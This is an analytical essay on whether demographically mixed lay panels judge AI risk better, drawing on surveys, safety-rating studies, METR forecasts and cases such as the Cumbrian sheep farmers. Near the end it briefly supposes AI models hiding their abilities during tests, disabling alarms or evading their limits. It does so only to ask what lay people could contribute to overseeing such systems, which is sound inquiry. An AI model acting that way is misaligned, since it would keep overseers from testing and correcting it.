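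If dislike of risk explained the whole difference between men and women, cautious men and cautious women should have agreed too, and they didn't. But one lottery question is only a rough measure of how much people dislike risk, and the women who took the $1,000 may have disliked it more than the men who did.

Job exposure is the other factor in the study. Women hold more of the administrative, clerical and service jobs that AI may disrupt. People with university degrees saw less risk in AI than people without them, but according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*, women still saw more risk than equally educated men. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or automate them, so the threat of being replaced doesn't fully explain the gap either.

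In an experiment within the survey, participants read about an employer considering generative AI. The researchers varied the stated chance that it would create more jobs than it destroyed. When the chance was 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. When a net gain was certain, the gap almost disappeared. Women also became more supportive of government regulation as job losses grew more likely, while men's support barely changed.

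### Values, knowledge or heuristics?

The gap could make a panel's estimates more accurate only if it comes from a difference in knowledge or heuristics. Women might know things that men don't, such as how office software fails in practice, or they might use a different heuristic, such as ignoring any benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated. But they might instead be less willing on average to gamble, which is a difference in values and wouldn't make the estimates more accurate.

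The experiment suggests that the difference in support between men and women came mostly from their values. Everyone who saw the 30% version read the same odds, so men and women could differ in their support without differing in their estimates. Some participants may have distrusted the figure. A clerk might also accept that the company would gain jobs overall but expect to lose her own, because she knows how easily software could do her work. But she could lose her job even when a net gain was certain, and the gap in support closed in that case.

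Magistro and colleagues used education as their main measure of job exposure to AI and didn't test whether exposed women knew more about AI's effects. Their study therefore doesn't show that exposure gives people private information, although it might. A payroll clerk, for example, might know which mistakes an AI system would make with the payroll.

People's answers in their own words offer weak evidence that men and women use different heuristics. Northeastern Global News reports that women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits were. Perhaps women are more likely to discount a benefit they can't name, while men are more likely to assume that a new technology will be beneficial. A simpler explanation is that more women may not know what the benefits are, since women in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* reported using AI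 less than men and knowing less about it.

A survey could separate these explanations by asking people how likely an outcome is and then what likelihood they would accept. Asking whether risks outweigh benefits combines the two judgments.

People in different countries can also judge AI risk differently while using the same heuristics. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues linked people's fear of AI in an occupation to a mismatch between the psychological traits they think the job needs and those they think AI could have. This model of individuals' fears also predicted how fears varied between countries. People in two countries could therefore apply the same rule and reach different answers because, for example, those in one country expect more warmth from doctors.

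### Fear of catastrophe

A group that worries more about losing jobs to AI may not necessarily worry more about human extinction. In October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinions of AI in general also differed by age, with 65% of people under 30 saying it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

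Politico polled voters on a similar question in September 2026. The Blaze (2026) reports that 17% of Republican voters and the same share of Democratic voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 17% of Republican voters and 26% of Democratic voters saw a significant risk. The Blaze complained that the results didn't show what different age groups, genders or classes thought, so we can't use the poll to tell whether demographic groups differ more than the parties do.

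Whether women or men are more worried about AI depends on the fear and the sample. The closest evidence on gender comes from *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people. Women were slightly more afraid of a "cybernetic revolt", averaging 3.10 (SD 1.20) to men's 2.95 (SD 1.28), a difference of only *d* = 0.12. Men were more anxious about losing their jobs to AI (*d* = 0.12) and about interacting with it (*d* = 0.18). But the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a European survey in which 41% of women in the UK saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 34% of men.

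Cox's *Why Women Don't Trust AI* reports on *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a study of about 8,000 people in the UK. The study concluded that women use AI less mainly because they worry more about its effects on society, but its data show that gender does little to predict which risks people name. Women made up 51% of those who named a loss of human agency, the listed risk closest to losing control of AI. They made up 56% of those who named terrorism and 46% of those who named bias.

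The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public.

To compare the percentages with one another, suppose that concern follows a bell curve and that people answer yes when their concern passes a fixed level. The difference between two percentages then implies a standardised difference:

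| Question | Groups compared | Approximate *d* | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of a "cybernetic revolt" | Women and men | 0.12 | *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* |
| Threat to job security (UK) | Women 41%, men 34% | 0.19 | University of Exeter |
| Significant or near-certain risk to humanity | Democratic voters 43%, Republican voters 34% | 0.24 | The Blaze |
| AI is bad for society | Under 30 65%, 40 and over 53% | 0.31 | The Pulse of NH |
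| Positive effect on the United States | Experts 57.5%, public 42.0% | 0.39 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| High risk of human extinction | Democrats 40%, Republicans 24% | 0.45 | The Pulse of NH |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | Democrats 66%, Republicans 36% | 0.77 | The Pulse of NH |

On these figures, party predicts how someone judges AI better than gender does, with age in between. By the two-group formula, mixing groups with a difference of 0.45 could improve accuracy about five times as much as mixing groups with a difference of 0.20, but only if the groups' errors differ in the same way as their fears. They may not, because nobody defined "high risk" for respondents. A Democrat and a Republican could both put the chance of extinction at 5%, but only one might call that high.

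Even the larger gaps between groups leave plenty of overlap. Party accounts for about 5% of the variation in fear of extinction (*d* = 0.45). This is consistent with CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which found in a September 2026 survey of 2,051 Americans that views of AI don't closely follow age or partisanship. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, so an organiser who wanted both optimists and pessimists on a panel would learn more by asking candidates whether they expect AI to take jobs than by asking their age.

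How much people use AI also varies with their outlook. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, 26% of people who were optimistic about AI's effects on society used it frequently, compared with 13% of those who saw it as a big risk to society, a standardised difference of about 0.5. Women's and men's rates of frequent use differed by one percentage point among the optimists and by five points among those who saw a big risk, though the latter group had only 232 people. These figures don't show whether using AI makes people more optimistic or optimists are keener to use it.

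Political and age gaps also vary by time and place. In 2021, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative Americans saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI for medical diagnosis. By 2026, Republicans were less worried than Democrats, at least about the larger dangers. Young Americans are more pessimistic about AI than older Americans, but *Beyond Positive Response Rates* found that younger Europeans were more willing than older ones to accept AI at work. Acceptance in that study ranged from 16% to 67% depending on what the AI would do, and gender differences were modest. Including more young people on a panel might therefore make it more pessimistic about AI in one country and more accepting of it in another.

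### Rating what AI produces

Surveys cover AI in general, but in studies of safety ratings many people see the same output, so we know they are judging the same thing. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts and scored their harmfulness on a five-point scale.

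The raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows the probability that a rater from the first group gave a higher score than one from the second, where 0.5 means no difference. The figures in brackets are the standardised differences that these probabilities imply if scores follow a bell curve.

| Groups compared | Harmful to you? | Harmful to others? |
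| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and White | 0.57 (0.25) | 0.53 (0.11) |
| Women and men | 0.55 (0.18) | 0.52 (0.07) |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 0.503 (0.01) | 0.502 (0.01) |

The gaps between ethnic groups and between genders shrank by more than half when raters predicted other people's reactions to the images instead of reporting their own. So the groups differed more in how the images affected them personally than in how they thought the images would affect people in general. A panel that has to estimate harm to the whole population has a task closer to predicting other people's reactions.

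Raters disagreed a great deal, whatever group they belonged to. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked images that had divided earlier raters, so the figure exaggerates disagreement about ordinary images. Raters from the same group agreed only slightly more with one another than with outsiders. Agreement among Black raters was 1.12 times their agreement with everyone else, and the ratio for women was 1.04.

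The highest ratio was 1.39, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. If their agreement with outsiders had been at the overall level of 0.24, their agreement with one another would have been about 0.33. That is still low enough to allow a lot of disagreement within the group, so it would be a mistake to recruit one young Black rater to represent all of them.

Rastogi and colleagues nevertheless call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints. They simulated small rating teams by repeatedly drawing five scores for each image from one group and five from everyone else. In the bias category, which had 450 images, teams of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 6%) that the other teams passed as safe. A company checking its image generator could reasonably care about that 6%, even though ethnicity poorly predicts how any one person will rate an image.

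The study also compared the 637 raters with earlier raters trained in safety policy. The trained raters marked as safe many biased images that the wider pool considered harmful. This could mean a varied pool notices more, or that fewer things qualify as harmful under the policy guidelines. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

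*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of chatbots, also found that combinations of categories mattered. It analysed ratings by 252 people of 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Adding the separate effects of ethnicity and gender would not correctly predict these women's ratings. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters, so the more specific findings are uncertain.

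The gap is much larger in Homan and colleagues' opening example. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive. Some White raters may also have missed the reference, in which case a Black rater could have improved their judgment by explaining it. But nine White raters called the reply unsafe without that help, and about seven Black raters didn't.

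### From offence to catastrophe

Safety ratings are good evidence about offensive outputs, one of the risks of AI. They are much weaker evidence about how groups judge the chance of catastrophe, because the tasks have little in common. A rater sees the whole image and only has to report a reaction or predict someone else's. Estimating the chance that people lose control of AI requires thinking through a long series of events that nobody has seen.

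The history of lynching gives some people a reason to notice what is wrong with the chatbot's reply. No ethnic group or gender has a comparable history with losing control of AI. People may have other relevant experience, such as with institutions that ignored their warnings, but a study of images doesn't test whether that experience changes their forecasts.

The age gaps don't match either. Young and old raters scored the images almost identically, while young Americans are clearly more likely than older ones to call AI bad for society. If sensitivity to harmful outputs and pessimism about AI were much the same thing, we would expect an age gap in both. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to predict people's views of catastrophe from the images they find offensive.

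### A forecast that events can settle

The surveys and ratings don't show whether two groups' errors would fall on opposite sides of the truth, because nobody knows the right answers. A forecast from spring 2026 is more useful here. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability. This is the model's time horizon, and it is expressed as the time a person would need for the task. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026.

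When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters (people with an outstanding track record in forecasting) and 3 hours for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

If no model had improved on that result, the public would have been slightly too low and the other two groups slightly too high. The table shows what averaging the public's and the experts' medians would achieve for three possible outcomes:

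| Longest horizon at year-end | Public (3.0) | Experts (3.4) | Average (3.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 hours | 0.1 too low | 0.3 too high | 0.1 too high |
| 3.5 hours | 0.5 too low | 0.1 too low | 0.3 too low |
| 8 hours | 5.0 too low | 4.6 too low | 4.8 too low |

Bracketing occurs only in the first outcome, and even there the average is no closer to the true value than the public's median. In the other two, averaging in the public's forecast makes the experts' forecast worse.

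Later evidence makes the first outcome very unlikely. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is for 50% reliability, as many of METR's figures are, the 80% horizon would be shorter. But if the 80% horizon grew at the same rate, it would have passed 3.5 hours within three weeks of the Mythos result and would reach about 14 hours by the end of the year. At half that rate, it would reach more than 6 hours.

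All three groups' forecasts were therefore probably too low, by far more than the half-hour between their medians. This may be because they shared a starting point. Anyone who looked up METR's record in April would have started from the same 1.5 hours, unlike the people in Landemore's Milwaukee example, who started from different cities. Expecting the record to double by December probably already seemed bold.

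METR's measurements are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the reading had been close to 3 hours, we could not have reliably determined which group was nearest, but a reading several times higher would leave little doubt that all the groups were too low.

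Whether METR's measure reflects real work is also disputed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations from METR's chart. He may be right about real work, but the forecasters had to predict METR's measure.

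The groups were much further apart on when a model would first complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Superforecasters' median was 2028, experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. If the horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, a model should have reached eight hours around October 2026. In that case, all three medians were too late, even though they spanned nine years.

This is only an indirect test of demographic mixing, because the institute compared people by expertise and forecasting record. But knowledge of AI presumably differs more between experts and the public than between men and women, so mixing genders would probably have done no better at correcting this error. Experts already vary widely among themselves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement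 between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

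## What could lay citizens notice about AI risk that specialists miss?

Adding the public's forecasts would probably not have corrected the experts' error about METR's time horizon. But predicting a benchmark result gives lay people little chance to use what they know. A care worker may know, for example, that her colleagues paste residents' medical notes into a chatbot whenever the official software is slow.

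An organiser can put four tests to anything that a lay person might add:

1. Do specialists lack it?
2. Does it bear on the question that the panel has to answer?
3. Is it reliable?
4. Does it vary between demographic groups?

The chatbot's developer may already know about the medical notes from its own usage data, in which case the care worker adds nothing new. Her observation is relevant to privacy, but not to whether the model could help someone make a weapon. How much weight it deserves also depends on whether she sees it happen every week or heard about it once from a friend.

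If the observation passes the first three tests, it is a reason to include care workers, or lay people in general. But it is a reason to mix genders, ethnicities, ages or classes only if some of these groups are more likely than others to know about it.

Lay people can contribute a local fact, like the one about the notes, or a heuristic, such as doubting any safety figure from a salesman. They can also contribute a goal, such as putting residents' dignity before speed, which may change the panel's decision but not the accuracy of its estimates.

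### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986, rain carrying radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident fell on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The following month, the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. It expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks, but they lasted until 2012 on some farms.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) explains what went wrong. The scientists had assumed that the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it so that plants can't absorb it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, roots can still take it up, so the sheep kept eating contaminated grass.

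The farmers knew about sheep, though not about this chemistry. Scientists tried spreading bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, on plots and fencing sheep on each one. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming and lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but the farmers knew there wasn't enough of it.

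These local facts pass the first three tests but fail the fourth, because the farmers learned them through their work. A woman running a hill farm would know them as well as a man would, and a shopkeeper of the same age, ethnicity and class as the farmers probably wouldn't.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans object to calling the farmers lay people, because they were experts on hill sheep who lacked only certificates. If they are right, the case supports looking for people with relevant experience more than it supports choosing a panel by lottery, since a lottery would rarely pick a sheep farmer.

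The farmers also judged officials by their past conduct. Many had lived near the nuclear site now called Sellafield long enough to remember the secrecy that followed a reactor fire there in 1957, so they suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Officials dismissed the idea, but it was partly right. Scientists later attributed about half of the caesium to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

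### AIDS activists and drug trials

When American researchers tested AIDS drugs in the 1980s, they often gave some patients a placebo and barred everyone from taking other medicines. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists challenged these trials. The activists knew that some patients had their pills analysed to check for the placebo, others shared pills so that everyone would get some of the drug, and others secretly took forbidden medicines. Results that assumed patients followed the rules could therefore be wrong.

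The activists' heuristic was to design trials for the way desperate people really behave. Some statisticians already favoured more practical trials, but the activists knew how patients were breaking the rules and could put pressure on researchers. They also had a goal of their own, to get treatment to dying people as soon as possible.

The activists weren't always right. Some who had campaigned for faster drug approval came to think they had settled for too little evidence. In 1994 one group asked the US drug regulator not to rush approval of a new drug before a larger trial had tested it.

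Social identity mattered more here than it did in Cumbria. Many of the activists were gay men, who already had a political movement and had good reason to be wary of doctors, since American psychiatrists had classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. But the activists knew what happened in the trials because they were patients or knew patients, and a healthy gay man with no connection to a trial would not have known.

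The leading activists were also mostly white, educated and middle class. Women and people who injected drugs complained instead that researchers often kept them out of trials altogether. Their complaint comes closer to passing the fourth test, because a trial that excludes women can't show whether a drug works differently in them, and the excluded women had the most reason to point that out.

### What happened on the bridge

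Landemore uses the muggings in New Haven to show that residents can do better than experts, in this case the police. She calls her example "slightly idealized" and says everyone shared the same goal "at least as I have reconstructed it". The news report she cites, the New Haven Independent's *And Wooster Square Said Let There Be Light And There Was*, differs from her version on important points. So do the residents' notes of a meeting with city officials, posted on SeeClickFix, a website for reporting local problems.

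| | Landemore's version | Local accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar lamps | Somebody at a meeting asks about them | The city's lighting specialist devises the solution |
| Federal money | Another participant suggests it | The meeting notes mention it as part of the city's plan |
| End of the muggings | No reports after the lamps go in | The last one is on Christmas Eve, almost eight months before the lamps go in |

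The newspaper reported that a police officer had arrested the muggers and that the city had put up a temporary spotlight. Residents also credited a camera and new lights in nearby car parks. The solar lamps may have kept the bridge safe and certainly made people feel safer, but they can't have caused a fall in crime that happened before the city installed them. Landemore's name appears among the website's commenters, so she may have known things the newspaper missed.

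The residents did contribute local facts. One complained that the bridge was "unbelievably dark" while a less busy bridge nearby had two lights. Another wrote, in SeeClickFix's *Another mugging*, that the attacks were predictable because they came between 5:30 and 7 in the evening. Someone also found a peephole that the muggers' lookouts had used to watch for victims. The residents kept pressing the city until it made the bridge a priority.

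All this came from living nearby and walking home, which supports including residents. But the solution came from a specialist who knew about lighting, and nothing in the local accounts links any of the ideas to gender, ethnicity, age or class.

### Does social position give people knowledge?

Standpoint theory offers the best-known argument that demographic inclusion can bring cognitive diversity. Sandra Harding, a philosopher who helped develop the theory, argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research should start from the lives of people at the bottom of a social hierarchy, because people at the top have less need to notice how it works. For example, a cleaner has to learn her employer's habits and moods to keep her job, but the employer doesn't need to know hers.

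Alison Wylie gives a similar example in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). Blanche White, the heroine of Barbara Neely's detective novels, is a Black domestic worker who solves crimes partly because her employers hardly notice her. Wylie argues that standpoint theorists need not believe that all members of a group think alike, or that being oppressed automatically makes someone know more.

Briana Toole, a recent defender of standpoint epistemology, sets out three claims in *Recent Work in Standpoint Epistemology* (2021): what people can know depends partly on their social position, some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in knowing about certain matters, and people have to achieve that advantage because it doesn't come automatically with the position.

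Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) recounts the origin of the term "sexual harassment", which shows why a standpoint takes work as well as experience. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no good name for her reason for leaving. She then met other women with similar experiences, and they recognised the pattern and named it only after comparing what had happened to them.

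This makes standpoint theory an awkward justification for matching a panel to the census. A lottery can select people by social position, but it can't ensure that they have compared and explained their experiences. A warehouse worker picked at random knows how the scheduling software affects her, but a union representative who has handled two hundred complaints about it is more likely to know whether the worker's case is typical.

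One objection to the theory, raised by Helen Longino in the 1990s, is that we must already have an account of how society works to know which social positions give the clearest view of it, and whoever supplies that account has a social position too. This is a serious problem for a general ranking of standpoints, but less so for particular claims, such as whether penned sheep lose condition, which people can often check without a theory of society.

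Lidal Dror argues in *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023) that any epistemic advantage oppressed people have is contingent. They often have more relevant experience and more reason to think about it, but in principle others could learn the same things. If Dror is right, a panel can get much of this knowledge by calling witnesses rather than adding members. Membership still helps when nobody else would think to ask the witness the right question.

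In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns that the members of a disadvantaged group who take part in influential discussions are often its better-off members. If everyone else defers to them, the people in the worst position may still be overlooked.

People within a group also have very different experiences. The sociologist al-Gharbi argues in *Positionality and Homogeneity in Social Research* that this variety is a reason to increase diversity by including many members of a group. If there were one uniform "black experience", he writes, a single Black researcher could represent all the others. He adds that the aim is to include people with different life experiences and relationships, without assuming in advance what their views will be.

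This is a good argument against having one token member, but the same variety makes demographic categories less useful to an organiser looking for a particular experience. Al-Gharbi thinks experiences still differ systematically between groups, which is surely true of some experiences, such as being stopped by the police.

### What people foresee when researchers ask them

Researchers have asked lay people to imagine the harms AI might do, but few have compared demographic groups. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) says that research on how demographic background and past discrimination affect people's sensitivity to AI harms is only beginning.

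*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants thought of uses for today's AI and for much more capable AI five to ten years from now. Each then chose one use and described what could happen if people misused it, if it worked badly, or if nobody developed it.

Of the answers about misuse, 35% mentioned social and psychological harms, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harms. Mun and colleagues describe the harms as complementary to those on experts' lists and give distrust of institutions as an example. That may overstate the difference, because one of the expert lists they compare against has a category for trustworthiness. Specialists can also know about harms that published lists omit, so a fairer test would give specialists and lay people the same task. The results on harms combine everyone's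 answers, so they don't show whether ethnic or age groups named different harms.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news in five years' time. They kept 119 stories after removing those that were off topic or probably written by AI. The writers were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 technology developers.

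News consumers, content creators and developers all wrote about job losses, fake news and polarisation. News consumers wrote more about well-being, including addiction and depression. Content creators wrote the most about the quality of journalism, and developers were the main group to raise security. Among content creators, 29% thought a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content wouldn't work, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. The groups were small, so this gap could be due to chance.

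Occupation therefore seems to affect which harms people think of. But the instructions probably exaggerated the effect, because each group had to write about a main character in their own role, which would naturally lead journalists, for example, to mention bad journalism.

The study by Kieslich and colleagues can't show whether demographic groups foresee different harms, since 106 of the 119 writers were White and most had degrees. The researchers noticed that Polish writers connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine, which suggests that where people live affects which harms they think of. They also found that nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts had already identified. This isn't surprising, since the task was about the news, but it shows that lay people can miss harms that specialists see.

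*My Future with My Chatbot* (2024) offers the most direct comparison of demographic groups. In the study, 106 Americans wrote stories about personal chatbots five years in the future. The researchers tested whether nine characteristics, including gender, race, age, education, income and experience of discrimination, predicted who would describe good or bad effects.

White writers were more likely than others to describe bad effects in their stories (30 of 51, or 59%, compared with 24 of 55, or 44%), and this was the only statistically significant difference. Gender made almost no difference. People who had experienced more discrimination described good effects less often, as standpoint theorists might expect, but that result could easily be due to chance.

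The result for race could be due to chance too. The researchers ran 18 tests, one for each pairing of nine characteristics with two outcomes, and on average about one in 20 tests comes out significant even when there is no real effect. *My Future with My Chatbot* treats the result as exploratory. The analysis also covers only whether a writer described any bad effect, so it can't show whether White and non-White writers had different harms in mind.

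The rarest answers may be the most valuable to a panel. One writer thought that chatbots might lead people to abandon religion, and another that they could help people with ADHD. Only one member needs to have such an idea for the whole panel to hear it. Only a much larger study that recorded who had each idea could show whether demographic mixing brings in more of these rare ideas.

None of these studies shows that lay people's predictions are reliable. Participants in the two story-writing studies read about the technology's limitations, such as inaccuracy and bias, before writing, so some of their ideas may have come from the instructions. The stories about the news are set in 2028, when researchers could count how many of the harms had happened.

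### Putting AI knowledge to the tests

The table gives a rough judgment of what lay people might add. It leaves out the second test because relevance depends on the question the panel has to answer.

| What lay people might know | Do specialists lack it? | Is it reliable? | Does it vary between demographic groups? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people misuse AI tools at work | Often, if staff hide it | Yes, about their own workplace | Yes, where groups do different jobs |
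| How safeguards fail in ordinary use | Partly | About what happened, less so about why | Mostly through job, language and disability |
| Who bears the harm | Sometimes | About their own case, less so about how common it is | Yes, for discrimination |
| How institutions behave under pressure | Partly | Uncertain | Plausibly, but evidence is lacking |
| How people could lose control of advanced AI | Rarely | Unknown | No good evidence |

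Suppose a company assures a panel that staff check every letter its AI system writes to customers. A panel member who does this kind of work might point out that people with sixty letters left at four o'clock approve them without reading them. Specialists in workplace safety know that people grow careless about checking a machine's work, but they may not know that this employer sets a daily quota. The panel could then ask to see how long staff spend on each letter.

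Gender can be a useful proxy for this kind of knowledge when men and women do different jobs, but inviting someone who does the job is more reliable than hoping a gender-balanced panel will include one.

Knowledge of who bears the harm is the strongest candidate for the fourth test. In Homan and colleagues' example of the lynching tree, ethnicity is closely connected with the relevant history, and no occupation would be an obvious substitute. Even so, someone an AI system has discriminated against knows what happened to her, but she would need data to know how often the system does it to others.

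The value of people's experience with institutions is harder to assess. The Cumbrian farmers were partly right to distrust official reassurances, and people who have fought a benefits office or an employer may have learned similar lessons. Such experience probably varies with class and ethnicity. Whether it would help them judge an AI company depends on how much the company resembles the institutions they know.

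### Where nobody has much experience

Lay people can report near-term harms they have experienced. But a panel of bus drivers, nurses and pensioners would have little direct knowledge to add about losing control of advanced AI. Nobody has lived through a lasting loss of control, and the people who build and test AI systems have most of the existing experience with systems evading their limits.

Lay people sometimes mention catastrophic AI risk without being prompted. In Mun and colleagues' survey, 5.8% of participants (about 17 people) mentioned extinction when describing how people could misuse AI. In Kieslich and colleagues' study, where participants wrote stories about the news, only technology developers wrote about losing control of AI. Neither task was designed to draw out fears of catastrophe, so these results don't mean that lay people are unconcerned. But even if lay people are worried,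 that doesn't show they know something about the danger that specialists don't.

Lay people may still help with parts of the problem. Control of an AI system depends partly on what people do, such as whether staff report a fault that would delay a launch, or whether a manager will switch off a profitable system. Many people have seen colleagues ignore alarms or skip safety checks to save time. Other parts, such as whether a model could hide its abilities during a test, are technical. A nurse could explain what usually happens to an alarm that goes off too often, but not whether an AI model could prevent it from going off.

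## Can lay citizens judge whether AI companies are trustworthy?

A nurse may be able to tell whether an AI company keeps its word, even if they can't tell whether its model could disable an alarm. If so, lay people could help assess the danger indirectly, by judging whose assurances to believe.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In their model, it depends partly on how ready you are to trust people in general, and partly on three qualities that you see in the other party:

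- **Ability:** they have the skills that the task requires.
- **Benevolence**, or goodwill: they want to do you good, apart from any profit to themselves.
- **Integrity:** they stick to principles that you find acceptable.

A person can have some of these qualities without the others. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to an employee might tell others about mistakes she confided to him. A mentor who means well but doesn't understand the company could accidentally damage her career.

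Being predictable isn't enough to earn trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody would trust him with bad news. Similarly, a company that always puts profit first has integrity, in this sense, only for people who accept that principle.

Judging an AI company's ability usually takes technical knowledge. Lay people can more easily judge its integrity, because the evidence is whether it acts consistently, whether its actions match its words, and what credible outsiders say about it.

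Goodwill is harder to judge. Mayer and colleagues think people learn about it slowly, by dealing with someone over time, and a panel may meet a company's staff for only a few hours. Their model is also about one individual trusting another, whereas a company's attitude to the public can change when it gets new managers or investors. A panel would therefore do better to ask what the company does when protecting people costs it money.

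### Judging the speaker instead of the claim

People often judge experts they don't understand. Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2007) call the skill they use "ubiquitous discrimination", and think people acquire it simply by growing up in a society where they must choose between politicians, salespeople and tradesmen. People who live or work close to the experts can develop a sharper version, "local discrimination", as the Cumbrian farmers did by living near Sellafield.

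Collins and Evans's best example is the 1969 Moon landing. Film of the astronauts proves little, since a space agency could have faked it. But people can have a good reason to believe in the landing without knowing anything about rockets. Most know that such a huge conspiracy would probably have leaked, and that the Soviet Union would have been delighted to expose it.

But the same skill often misleads people. Collins and Weinel (2011), in *Transmuted Expertise*, regard its everyday form as the least reliable way for outsiders to judge experts. Many people distrusted Richard Nixon because he sweated and had a dark jaw, though he looked the same whether or not he was telling the truth. In Britain, many parents feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, although there was no evidence that it did.

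Outsiders are better at judging trustworthiness when the distortion is gross. *Defending Expertise*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the example of the tobacco industry, which paid for research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence:

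- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- whether either has an interest or a bias
- how often each has been right in the past

Counting experts helps only if they think at least partly for themselves. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, her endorsement raises the probability that it is true to 67%. Endorsement by a second expert with the same record who works independently would raise it to 80%. But if the second expert is just as likely to follow the first expert's wrong endorsements as her right ones, the probability stays at 67%. Five employees who vouch for a safety test may therefore add no evidence beyond their manager's endorsement.

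On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

He thinks that past success may be the best evidence, because a question that only experts can answer today may later be one that anybody can answer. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right.

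In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that novices lack the expertise needed to use these sources well. A well-prepared industry advocate can outperform a real expert in debate. Dissenters can blame a consensus on groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can judge how much its members ought to rely on one another. Each side can accuse the other of having financial motives.

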